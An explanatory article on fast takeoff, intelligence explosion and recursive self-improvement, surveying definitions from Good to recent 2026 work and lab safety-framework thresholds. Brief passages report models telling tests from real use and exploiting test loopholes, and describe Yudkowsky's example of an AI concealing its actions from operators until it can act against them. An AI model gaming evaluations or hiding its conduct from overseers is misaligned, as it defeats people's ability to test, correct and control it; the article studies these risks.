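# Fast takeoff and the intelligence explosion: what the terms mean and which trends are cited as evidence

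## Where the idea came from and the basic concepts it uses

An intelligence explosion is a dramatic acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI itself. AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, the successors speed it up further, and advances that would have taken years arrive within months or less. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. A fast takeoff happens in a short time, and an intelligence explosion is its most commonly proposed cause.

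The idea is nearly as old as the electronic computer. For decades people discussed it mostly in science fiction, popular books and internet forums. It became a practical matter when AI companies began handing much of their programming and some of their research to AI systems.

### Good's argument

The standard version comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only a paragraph for it. Step by step, it runs like this:

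1. An ultraintelligent machine is by definition one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. The better machines could do the same in their turn, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

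Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." Later quotations often drop this condition. The flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964* has the full wording.

In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a 1959 report for IBM, Good had already predicted an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one, with only a "very short transition period" before a great many excellent machines existed. In his 1951 BBC talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing asked where people would be if a machine came to "think more intelligently than we do", but he did not discuss machines designing other machines.

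If an ultraintelligent machine is possible, steps 1 to 3 are hard to fault, but step 4 has a problem. A machine that designs better than people also has a harder job than they had, because it has to improve on itself, and its successor's job is harder still. Good's conclusion depends on each improvement making the next one at least as easy, and he gave no argument that it would.

The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument premise by premise and found that it depends mostly on a missing assumption he calls the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This could be false because intelligence has an upper limit, or because more intelligent systems turn out not to be better designers. Returns could also diminish, so that a 10% gain in one generation yields 5% in the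 next and 2.5% in the one after. Gains that keep halving never add up to more than about 21%, however many generations follow. To conclude that the improvements will come soon, Chalmers also has to assume that the machines will run on hardware much faster than the human brain.

Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, acknowledged that machine intelligence might have a "ceiling", and suggested in a note that a brain with too many neurons might become as unmanageable as an oversized business. He still thought it "odds on" that no ceiling exists, but said little about why. In the same essay he guessed that all this would happen in 1978, and by 1965 he expected the machine before the end of the century. The missed dates don't refute his argument, which is only about what would follow if such a machine existed, but they are a reason to discount the word "unquestionably".

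In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the unargued step as a question about returns on investment, namely how much an AI system's abilities grow when it uses them to improve itself. He illustrates this with the first nuclear pile to sustain a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi started up in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces by splitting atoms. It dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes.

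The neutron level doubled that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out after a delay. Had k reached 1.0006 on the immediate neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky says he is not using the pile to argue by analogy, and uranium is a poor model of research. But the example separates two questions that Good did not distinguish, whether each round of reinvestment yields more than the last and how long a round takes.

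Another objection is that "intelligence" may not be a single thing, or may not be measurable across people and machines. Chalmers answers that the argument doesn't depend on the word. It needs some capacity that amplifies itself, so that a system with more of it is proportionately better at building systems that have it, and he offers programming ability as a candidate. The process could start with a system well below human level overall, provided it was good enough at improving itself or designing successors. Whether other abilities would rise along with programming is a separate question, and the answer may differ between abilities such as scientific skill and wisdom. Most of the present debate concerns this narrower version of the argument, with the ability to do AI research as the capacity that amplifies itself.

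### How companies build a frontier model

In 1965, Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and his guess has held up well. Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which are huge collections of adjustable numbers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. They are loosely inspired by the connections between nerve cells. A frontier lab is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day.

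Making such a model begins with pretraining. The lab feeds the network an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and the network predicts what comes next at each point. An algorithm compares each prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the network's numbers slightly to make the next prediction better. Repeating this over trillions of words gives the network a broad command of language, facts and programming. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by academics and AI company researchers, reports that training runs can now last three months or more.

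A freshly pretrained network continues text rather than following instructions, so the lab trains it further, in a stage called post-training. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the algorithm strengthens whatever produced the successful attempts. The method suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an attempt in moments. Chan and colleagues consider it an open question how widely the method generalises, because feedback in a field like biology is slower, noisier and more expensive. AI research seems to offer better feedback, because an AI system can quickly test many changes to a program and see which ones help.

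The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey written with guidance from over 100 experts, found that gains in capability increasingly come from post-training, the techniques that labs apply after a model's initial training. One of these, inference-time scaling, lets a model use more computation on a question by generating intermediate steps before its final answer. It brought especially large gains on hard problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

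Before release, the lab tests what the model can do and how dangerous it might be, and the results can change the product. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. But Bengio and colleagues also found that reliable testing had become harder, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

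Public release comes last and may matter least for an intelligence explosion. As Chan and colleagues point out, labs use the relevant models internally first, and they could automate much of their research without anyone outside noticing. A lab can start using a new model to help build the next one while the public is still using the previous one.

### Compute and software progress

Every stage of this uses compute, the quantity of computation available to a lab. Labs use it to train models, to run trained models, and to carry out experiments, which often means training smaller models to see whether an idea works. These uses compete, since a chip running an AI system that does research cannot also be testing that system's ideas. This is one reason a lab with an unlimited supply of clever AI systems might still have to wait for results.

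Hardware advances supply more chips or better ones, while software progress lets a lab do more with a fixed amount of compute through better algorithms, data and code. If a new training method produces an equally good model with half the computation, the lab can train two such models with the computation it used to need for one, or use all of it to train a single better model. Software progress also reduces the computation needed to run models, so the same chips can run more of them at once.

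Hardware and software improvements feed back at very different speeds. A better chip design adds computing power only after years of manufacturing and construction, while a better model can be used in the lab almost immediately. In terms of Fermi's pile, hardware supplies the delayed neutrons and software the immediate ones. Chan and colleagues concentrate on an explosion driven by software alone because it would not have to wait for new factories.

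### Agents, benchmarks and the work of AI research

A chatbot answers a message and stops, while an AI agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools to open files, write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how agents changed work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Between 2023 and 2025, staff got short pieces of code from chatbots and copied them into their files. Coding agents then began to write and edit whole files, and by mid-2026 agents were running code themselves and delegating hours of work to other agents. This change matters for the feedback process because having a person copy every result from one window to another limits its speed.

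Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to measure what models and agents can do. In SWE-bench, a well-known programming benchmark, a model is given the code of a real software project and a real bug report. It has to write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests. Scores rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when scores get that high, and they then need harder tasks to measure further progress. High scores are also limited evidence of how useful a model is at work, because benchmark tasks are clearly specified and easy to grade, and real work seldom is. Chan and colleagues caution that success on benchmarks may not lead to real productivity gains.

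To take over AI research, an AI system would have to do the work of building a frontier model, which Anthropic divides into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the computing infrastructure and oversee the training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and work out which ideas to try next. Both kinds of work include tasks that range from narrow to open-ended. A new employee might have to repair a broken export button. A more experienced employee gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and chooses the method. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter.

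Good treated "the design of machines" as a single activity, which a machine either surpasses people at or doesn't. In a frontier lab, this work consists of many jobs, and AI systems can take over some of them long before others. AI research automation is the share of this work that AI systems do without human labour. That share can rise for years before anything resembling Good's ultraintelligent machine exists, and the tasks left to people may slow the rest. Researchers can measure each job separately, so the modern version of his argument is easier to test than the original. The results are harder to interpret, though, because a large speed-up in one job may do little to speed up the work as a whole.

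The first question is whether the feedback process could keep accelerating once AI systems do most or all of this work, or whether rising difficulty and a shortage of compute would slow it. The second is whether current trends show the process starting. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues judged that the productivity gains from automation were not yet large enough to set off an explosion, but that newer systems were probably approaching that level.

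## Takeoff, intelligence explosion and singularity: definitions by speed and shape

Whether today's AI systems are close to setting off an intelligence explosion depends partly on how the term is defined. "Singularity", "intelligence explosion" and "takeoff" overlap in meaning, and none has a single agreed definition, so two people can expect the same future and still disagree about whether to call it fast.

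### The singularity

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the word "singularity" its present use. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes it as the point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules." Vinge thought this would happen when technology produced an intelligence greater than any human's, and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030.

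Vinge saw self-improving AI as only one route to the singularity. Large computer networks might "wake up", people might become so closely linked to their computers that the pair counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain. Fast technical progress without superhuman minds doesn't qualify, and Vinge expected it to produce only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He also distinguished machines that think like people but faster, which he called weak superhumanity, from minds that are qualitatively better. He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life.

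The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* spread the term further, focuses more on the pace of technology in general. In a short essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI (2007), Yudkowsky sorts such views into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a bolder one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technological change feeds on itself, so it keeps getting faster | The curves are smooth enough to predict when particular technologies will arrive |
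| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict what such minds will do without being as smart as they are |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to make still smarter ones | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, until physical limits intervene |

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099 is claiming to foresee a world run by minds beyond our own, which the event horizon school says nobody can do. The forecast also assumes that progress will keep its old pace after those minds take over the research, which the explosion school denies. Vinge fits the event horizon school only loosely, since he offered guesses about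 life after the singularity. In his slides for a later talk, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) described what comes afterwards as "less knowable" than what came before, a much weaker claim than total unpredictability.

Chalmers distinguishes three senses of "singularity". In the loose sense, it is any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, it is a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He adopts a sense between these two, in which a singularity is the intelligence explosion Good described, whether or not anything goes to infinity.

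He also divides the process into three stages. "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI will come before long (within centuries), AI+ soon after AI (within decades), and AI++ soon after AI+ (also within decades), unless something such as a war or a deliberate ban prevents it.

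Chalmers chose these periods to be cautious, and thought "within years" would also be reasonable for the later steps. But under these periods, a forty-year passage from AI to AI++ would satisfy his argument. In a later reply to critics, he defined a singularity as a "rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence", but did not specify how rapid.

### How long a takeoff lasts

Takeoff is the part of this process that can be timed, provided its start and end are defined. In his 2005 slides, Vinge called a takeoff soft if the transition takes years, perhaps with people still arguing about when it started and finished. He called it hard if the transition happens in a very short time, "perhaps less than 100 hours", without obvious warning signs. He listed Kurzweil among those who describe a soft takeoff.

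The best-known thresholds come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which classifies takeoffs by the time between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence. As AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, reports them, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. These categories don't cover a takeoff that lasts a few weeks. A larger problem, which AI Impacts also notes, is that the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred are ambiguous. AI systems are far better than people at some things and worse at others, so there may be no particular day on which they reach human level.

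The AI researcher Paul Christiano avoided this problem by defining takeoff speed in terms of world output, which economists already measure. His *Takeoff speeds* (2018) calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. The word "slow" is misleading, because such a takeoff would still be by far the fastest economic growth in history. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, while the world economy now grows by roughly 3% a year and takes more than two decades to double.

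Christiano expects a slow takeoff because he thinks someone will work out how to build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI before anyone builds the real thing. He thinks this version would already transform the economy almost as much. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of their debate, Yudkowsky rejects the second claim, arguing that a precursor can contain nearly all the technology and have hardly any of the effect. He points out that the prototypes the Wright brothers built before their Flyer were not just slower versions of it. He also thinks regulation and institutional delay would keep AI from showing up in economic statistics. If AI designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, patients don't get it much sooner, because approval takes up most of the time. He expects output to grow at about 5% a year until a superintelligent AI abruptly kills everyone. The test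 barely applies to that future unless an AI consuming the solar system counts as economic growth.

A milder version of the worry appears in the post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*. AI could improve gradually for years and yet remain such a small part of the economy that output moves only at the end. A reply under the post, evidently by Christiano, shows how fast AI would have to grow for this to happen. Suppose AI workers are perfect substitutes for people, human output stays at 1, and AI output triples every year:

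- Four years before AI output matches human output, it is 1/81, so total output is about 1.01.
- When AI output reaches 1, the total is 2.
- One year later AI output is 3 and the total is 4, which is the first doubling within a year.

In the four years before that doubling began, the total grew from 1.01 to 2. This is just under a doubling, and ordinary growth in human output would make up the difference, so tripling is about the borderline. If AI output grew tenfold each year, the total would have grown only about 12% in the four years before the first one-year doubling, reaching 1.125, and the takeoff would count as fast. The reply puts the chance of a fast takeoff by this test at 40–50%, up from an earlier 30%, with most of that probability close to the borderline. It adds that people and AI systems are likely to complement each other, which would bring the economic gains forward and make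 the takeoff slower.

Tom Davidson (2023) measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could automate 100%, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. He uses this definition in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the funder then called Open Philanthropy. Unlike Christiano's measure, Davidson's counts an AI system that could do an accountant's job even if no firm has yet bought it. The fixed weights matter because a task's share of the economy may shrink once AI does it cheaply, and a measure using current prices would then understate how much work AI had taken over.

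In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a summary of his own work, Davidson (2023) gave probabilities for how long takeoff would last, assuming that AI as generally capable as people arrives by 2100. He put about 10% on less than three months, 25% on less than a year, 50% on less than three years and 80% on less than ten. He called the numbers "not robust", especially the first. He expects such short periods partly because AI should automate AI research before the wider economy, so progress would already be accelerating when takeoff begins.

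Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI driving, in months or less, advances that would otherwise have taken years. At ten times today's pace, for instance, a year's worth of progress takes about five weeks. This definition doesn't require deciding what human level is or set a fixed end point, so it covers a process that starts below human level or stops well short of superintelligence.

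### The shapes of growth

Durations leave out how the pace changes along the way. For that, let A be some measure of AI capability and dA/dt the rate at which it is rising. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, classifies growth by how this rate depends on A. Three cases matter most:

- **Exponential growth:** dA/dt = kA, where k is a constant. A system twice as capable improves twice as fast, so the percentage growth rate never changes.
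- **Doubly exponential growth:** dA/dt = kA log A. The percentage growth rate rises as A rises, but only with its logarithm.
- **Hyperbolic growth:** dA/dt = kA². The percentage growth rate rises in proportion to A itself.

Here is one curve of each kind, starting from a capability of 2.

| Year (t) | Exponential: 2 × 2^t | Doubly exponential: 2^(2^t) | Hyperbolic: 10/(5 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
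| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 16 | 256 | 5 |
| 4 | 32 | 65,536 | 10 |
| 4.9 | 60 | 970 million | 100 |
| 5 | 64 | 4.3 billion | no finite value |

The hyperbola is the lowest of the three curves for almost the whole period. It goes to infinity at the end of year 5, and overtakes the doubly exponential curve less than a tenth of a second before then. A finite date at which a formula goes to infinity is a singularity in the mathematical sense. The other two curves are finite at every date.

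The time each doubling takes explains the difference. On the exponential curve it is always one year. On the hyperbola the first doubling takes 2.5 years, the next 1.25, the next 0.625 and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit within five years. Doublings on the doubly exponential curve also get shorter, at about 1, 0.58, 0.42 and 0.32 years, but they shrink so slowly that their sum grows without limit, and the curve therefore has no end date.

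The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a singularity of this kind in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI researchers running on those computers take over the work of making them faster. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three, and speed becomes infinite after four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and points out that it is logically independent of an intelligence explosion, because each generation could be faster than the last without being more intelligent.

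For the general case, Ord adds up the time needed for each small gain. If dA/dt = f(A), the total time to climb from a starting level A₀ to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from A₀ upwards. If that total is finite, there is a singularity. Economists usually assume that f(A) is a power of A, which gives a finite total for every power above 1. In such models, any growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity because the formula excludes doubly exponential growth.

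A run of rising growth rates is therefore poor evidence of a singularity. Ord describes a measure that grows 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continues, the measure after t months is roughly proportional to e^(0.05t²). After a year it is more than a thousand times its starting value, but it never reaches infinity. Ord also shows that when improvements come in separate rounds, a singularity requires the length of a round to shrink towards zero.

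Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite. Ord isn't sure that anybody in the field does, and treats the hyperbola as a curve that might fit over a large range of capability before some limit takes over. Kurzweil, the person most closely associated with the technological singularity, preferred the kA log A formula, which has no mathematical singularity. He said it is "hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world.

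The shape can also depend on the choice of measure. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, the standard rating of players' strength. But the scale is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Some measures can even go to infinity when little has changed. The average time a machine runs between failures becomes infinite once it stops making mistakes, which only means that its reliability has reached 100%.

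The shape of the curve also doesn't determine its speed. If AI made research ten times faster, exponential progress would stay exponential, but a decade of progress would arrive every year. Ord considers even that dangerous. A hyperbolic curve that wouldn't reach infinity for two centuries would be much less alarming for now.

### Speed, discontinuity, locality and cause

Many descriptions of a fast takeoff combine several ideas. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes it as a dramatic increase in capabilities over days or even hours, suggests self-improvement as a possible cause, and equates it mathematically with faster-than-exponential growth. The abstract of Christiano's post associates a fast takeoff with a "breakthrough within a small group". Any of these features could occur without the others.

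**Speed** is how long the passage takes, or how much capability rises in a given time.

**Discontinuity** means a break in the trend. According to *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, progress is discontinuous if capability, or its rate of change, jumps because AI has switched to a new mode of growth. A single hyperbolic trend has no such break but can still become extremely fast. The blog post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher than its neighbour but the slope is too steep to ski down safely. Progress can also be discontinuous but slow overall. For example, a discovery might suddenly double the share of tasks AI can do, followed by almost no progress for twenty years.

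Capability can also rise smoothly while its effects change abruptly. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI system that wants to act against its operators. While it can hide only 95% of what it is doing, it has a strong reason to wait. A slightly better system that can hide everything may act immediately, so a small improvement in ability can lead to a very large change in behaviour.

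**Locality** describes where the takeoff happens. It may occur inside one project while the rest of the world carries on as before, or across many companies and industries that buy from and copy one another. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this at length, though both expected very fast change eventually. An economy-wide measure such as Christiano's could miss a local takeoff until its products reached the market.

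**Cause** is whatever drives the acceleration. The introductory website AISafety.info points out that a hard takeoff does not require AI to improve itself. Human researchers might discover a much better training method when their company already has enormous data centres. If they applied it at full scale straight away, AI could go from below human level to far above it within one training run. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, is a small precedent. Yudkowsky notes that it broke the trend in Go-playing strength although it added only a little to earlier AI technology. DeepMind's researchers designed it without needing an AI system to do the research. AISafety.info reports that Yudkowsky now thinks ordinary improvement by people might produce large enough jumps before self-improvement gets going.

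Christiano holds the opposite combination of views. According to AISafety.info, he considers an intelligence explosion "very likely" but predicts a slow takeoff. These views are compatible because he defines "slow" by the order in which the doublings of output arrive. He expects the explosion to follow several years in which AI raises growth to around 19% a year. AI would then push growth much higher, partly by speeding up AI research.

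### One invented path under each definition

The numbers below describe a hypothetical five-year period. From year 2, AI systems at one company do most of the research behind the acceleration. They can do every cognitive task by the end of year 3 and are far beyond the best human experts nine months later. World output starts at 100.

| Year | Cognitive tasks AI could do at year's end | AI progress during the year, in years at the old pace | World output at year's end | Output growth |
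|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | – | 100 | – |
| 1 | 30% | 1.5 | 104 | 4% |
| 2 | 50% | 3 | 110 | 6% |
| 3 | 100% | 12 | 121 | 10% |
| 4 | 100% | 20 | 157 | 30% |
| 5 | 100% | 20 | 330 | 110% |

Whether this is fast depends on whose definition one applies.

| Definition | What matters on this path | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, hard takeoff | Nine months from human level to far beyond it | Not hard |
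| Bostrom | The same nine months | Moderate |
| Davidson | Three years from 20% to 100% of tasks | The middle of his 2023 range |
| Christiano | Output doubles in year 5 after growing only 57% in the previous four years | Fast |
| Chan and colleagues | Twelve years of progress in year 3, driven by AI | An intelligence explosion |
| Chalmers, core sense | Superintelligence well within decades, with AI building its successors | A singularity |
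| Mathematical singularity | The pace levels off at 20 times the old one | None |

Small changes to the story alter some of these results but not others. If businesses had adopted the early systems eagerly, so that output grew by 20% in each of the first four years, it would have reached 207 by the end of year 4, a full doubling before the one-year doubling began. The takeoff would then count as slow under Christiano's test, although the AI systems and their dates are the same.

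If the numbers in the table stayed the same but human researchers, using many new chips, were responsible for all the progress, Bostrom, Davidson and Christiano would classify the path just as before. Under Chan and colleagues' definition, it would no longer be an intelligence explosion, because AI would not be driving the acceleration.

It is harder to say when an explosion begins than to recognise it afterwards. In year 2 the company makes three years of progress in twelve months, and it is debatable whether that already counts as "years" in "months". Chan and colleagues concede that defining an explosion precisely enough to test for one is "tricky", and leave it to future work. Meanwhile, they suggest that governments collect figures on the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce and on how quickly algorithms become more efficient. These figures bear on an explosion's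 cause and pace, respectively, but there is no agreement yet on what values would mark its start.

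## What counts as recursive self-improvement

The feedback process behind an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI). Like "takeoff", the term has no settled definition. In 2026, well-informed people variously said in public that RSI had been happening for years, that it was close, and that it was not inevitable, without necessarily disagreeing about the facts.

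METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, points out that everyone who uses the term "recursive self-improvement" means some feedback in which the abilities of AI models affect how AI models improve. People disagree about how strong the feedback must be and how much of the work humans may still be doing.

### A program that rewrites itself

The strictest meaning comes from Yudkowsky, who popularised the term and may have coined it. In 2007 he defined a "seed AI" as an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Cunningham (2026) includes this in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a collection of definitions published since 1965. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote of "rewriting your own source code in RAM", which Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, takes as the original meaning. RAM is a computer's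 working memory, so the phrase describes a program that changes its own instructions while it is running.

According to *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a wiki page on the LessWrong forum, self-improvement is recursive only if the system improves its own ability to make improvements. A chess program that edits itself to play better chess has improved itself, but its next edit will be no easier than the last unless it has also become better at editing.

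The post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* distinguishes "hard" RSI from "easy" RSI. In its deliberately unrealistic example of hard RSI, a language model swaps one kind of component in its own network for another and somehow still works. The new version has the same memories and goals but needs less computation. In easy RSI, AI systems replace human researchers and develop other, better AI systems.

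The hard version requires an AI system to alter the network it runs on, and the altered system must be better at making the next alteration. Nothing public suggests that this has happened. Yudkowsky's seed AI was supposed to understand its own design, but today's models, as Lermen notes, have "no special insights into their own opaque functioning". An agent can rewrite the ordinary code it includes, such as the program that manages its tools, but the network stays the same, so the gains are limited to what better tools can get out of it.

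Lermen thinks the distinction changes some of the consequences, and at least two differences seem important. A program that edits itself might need only moments for each round, while a lab that trains a successor has to wait for the training run to finish. And a system that trains a new model from scratch may end up with one that has different goals, a problem already solved by a system that preserves its goals while editing itself.

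### A system that builds its successor without people

In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic applied the term "recursive self-improvement" to an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Under this definition, the system doesn't have to edit itself and can build an entirely new model, provided people have no part in making it. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, similarly defines the term for a general audience as building better versions "without human guidance".

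A lab might own a system capable of all this and still keep its researchers because of regulation, caution or habit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines research as automatable once AI can autonomously produce improvements at least as good as those of human researchers for the same cost, whether or not anyone has handed the work over.

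The most direct test would be to give a system compute and tell it to build a better model without human intervention. For the process to be recursive, the new model would have to pass the same test. By this standard, recursive self-improvement has not begun. "We are not there yet," Favaro and Clark wrote. Their evidence showed Claude matching or beating skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still far behind them in judging which goals to pursue.

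Passing the test would also reveal less than it might seem to, because a lab without people could be a very poor lab. Cunningham's collection includes three useful milestones from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra:

- **Adequacy:** machines can just barely do the work of a sector by themselves.
- **Parity:** removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing all the people.
- **Supremacy:** removing the people would make the sector more productive.

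A lab that had only reached adequacy would technically meet Favaro and Clark's definition, but its AI systems might take ten years to produce a successor that people and AI together could have built in one year. Autonomy would still be a historic achievement, but it would not cause an intelligence explosion.

### Acceleration that sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists, avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because its meanings cause so much confusion. They look instead for *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI systems can keep AI progress accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute.

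They apply this first to algorithmic efficiency, the part of software progress that reduces the computation needed for training. By one simple measure, it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, doubling about every nine months. But labs were also adding staff and chips during those years. Suppose a lab now froze both. If the next doublings took eight months, then seven, then six, the acceleration would be self-sustaining. If each took nine months, growth would be exponential. If they took twelve months and then eighteen, AI would still be contributing, but not enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

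The formal condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Here the relevant one is how much the amount of improvement made per year changes when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, and it has two parts:

1. Past discoveries directly make further discoveries easier or harder.
2. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which then contribute more to research.

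The acceleration is self-sustaining if the direct effect and the contribution of better models add up to more than 1. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect alone is well below 1. If it were 0.4 in AI, better models would have to contribute more than 0.6.

This test is looser than the autonomy test in one way and stricter in another. It allows people to remain in the process, as long as their number doesn't have to grow. But a fully automated lab can fail it if ideas become harder to find faster than the lab's AI researchers improve. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for a mathematical singularity, which is far more than most other writers require.

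While labs keep buying chips and hiring, even an unmistakable acceleration could come from the extra spending, so nobody can directly observe whether it is self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues therefore estimate the strength of the feedback. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. They calculate that each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for acceleration to sustain itself. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a gain of around 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, the required gain would roughly quadruple productivity, while the estimated gain would multiply it by about 2.4.

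By this test, too, the process had not begun when they wrote in September 2026. But the estimate is uncertain. In METR's July note, two of the economists called their calibration "very loose" and a first draft. Engineers may also overstate how much AI helps them, which would put the true figure further below 15%. Still, Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the figure has been rising, and don't rule out that it will pass the threshold soon. Even if it does, a shortage of data or compute could weaken the feedback again.

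METR lists the AI researcher Nathan Lambert among those who reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Clark has contrasted a "maximalist" version of RSI, in which a system designs its own successor, with a "prosaic" one, "a compounding speedup of the productivity of the AI labs themselves". The prosaic version could occur while people are still in charge and spending is still growing, so it could begin well before either of the stricter tests is met.

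### Any loop in which AI helps

Ord's definition is the most inclusive. It covers cases in which humans still do almost all the work and cases in which AI does all of it. It also covers feedback that only multiplies the speed of progress by a fixed amount, and feedback whose gains "quickly fizzle out". The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) gives a similar but shorter definition: "when AI systems help train their successors."

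A single example is enough to show that recursive self-improvement has begun, and Ord gives several. In 2016, researchers used AI to find better algorithms for training neural networks. In 2022, others used it to find a more efficient way to multiply matrices, an operation that neural networks perform constantly. More recently, AI systems have helped write the code for new models and have run experiments to improve them.

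One objection to Ord's definition is that it is too broad. Cunningham and colleagues remark that a technology contributing to its own improvement could describe almost any technology in human history. Smiths used hammers to make better hammers, and engineers have long used computers to design computer chips. Ord has a good reason for defining the term so broadly: he wants to compare weak feedback with explosive feedback, which he couldn't do if the term presupposed the result. The definition works less well in a headline. "Recursive self-improvement has begun" is true in Ord's sense but conveys almost nothing about what will happen next, and most readers will probably take it as a much stronger claim.

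### The thresholds in company safety frameworks

Frontier labs need a definition for their safety frameworks, which set out the precautions that different dangerous capabilities call for. Several labs have published frameworks that include capability levels for AI that speeds up AI research.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. It is less certain whether the April 2025 text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is still current. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework, but OpenAI still used it in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, to classify the hacking abilities of its Astra model. The OpenAI levels below come from the April 2025 text.

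| Company and level | What meets it | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, full substitution | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Log and monitor all critical AI development, pursue ambitious security research, check models for dangerous tendencies, publish risk reports |
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the baseline rate, probably because of automation | The same |
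| OpenAI, High | A model helps as much as a very good mid-career research engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024 | Security controls at the company's High standard |
| OpenAI, Critical | Either a superhuman research-scientist agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security controls |

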